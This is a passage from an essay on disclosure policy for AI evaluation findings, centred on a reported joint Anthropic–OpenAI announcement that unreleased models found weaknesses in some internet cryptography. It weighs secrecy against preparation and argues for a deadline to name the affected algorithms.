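Evaluators sometimes have good reason to delay publishing a finding. Kapoor and colleagues gave Apple advance notice of their app experiment, and security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Delay helps when a few people can fix the problem and an attacker would benefit from hearing about it. There is no reason to delay a finding that agents can do bookkeeping, because bookkeepers, colleges and employers all need to prepare and no attacker gains from the news.

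A much harder case arose on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data such as passwords and payments secret. Their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the government's post-quantum standards, which cover newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they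 had planned.

The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most software flaws, because publishing the method would help attackers immediately but defenders only slowly. No software update can fix the mathematics, and replacing encryption across the internet will take far longer than the four weeks Apple received. The replacement already exists, so a bank can begin switching without knowing how the attack works.

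But the secrecy caused problems within days. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" that filled with rumours, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Official statements added to the confusion. On December 2, three federal bodies issued a statement finding no immediate and widespread threat, while another statement, from the National Security Agency alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

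Keeping the algorithms' names secret also makes it harder to prepare. An organisation with hundreds of systems can't replace them all at once, and without the names it can't tell which to replace first. Some of its data may already be at risk, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical. But naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and they might need little more than the name and a capable model to find the attack themselves.

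The weaknesses may not stay secret anyway. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and they warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Nobody has published an estimate of how far other developers' models trail in cryptography. If the gap is similar to the 4 to 7 months AISI measured for hacking, others could find the same weaknesses before even Anthropic and OpenAI have finished switching, and most organisations will take longer.

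Withholding the methods therefore seems right for now, but I think the companies and the government should set a date for naming the affected algorithms, and tell operators of critical systems sooner, in confidence. Security researchers often give software makers about 90 days before disclosing a flaw. Cryptography may need longer, but a deadline would let organisations plan and keep the few people who know from delaying disclosure indefinitely. The companies could also release the discovery dates once they no longer help an attacker. Without those dates, outsiders can't work out how much of the lead time defenders spent waiting to be told.
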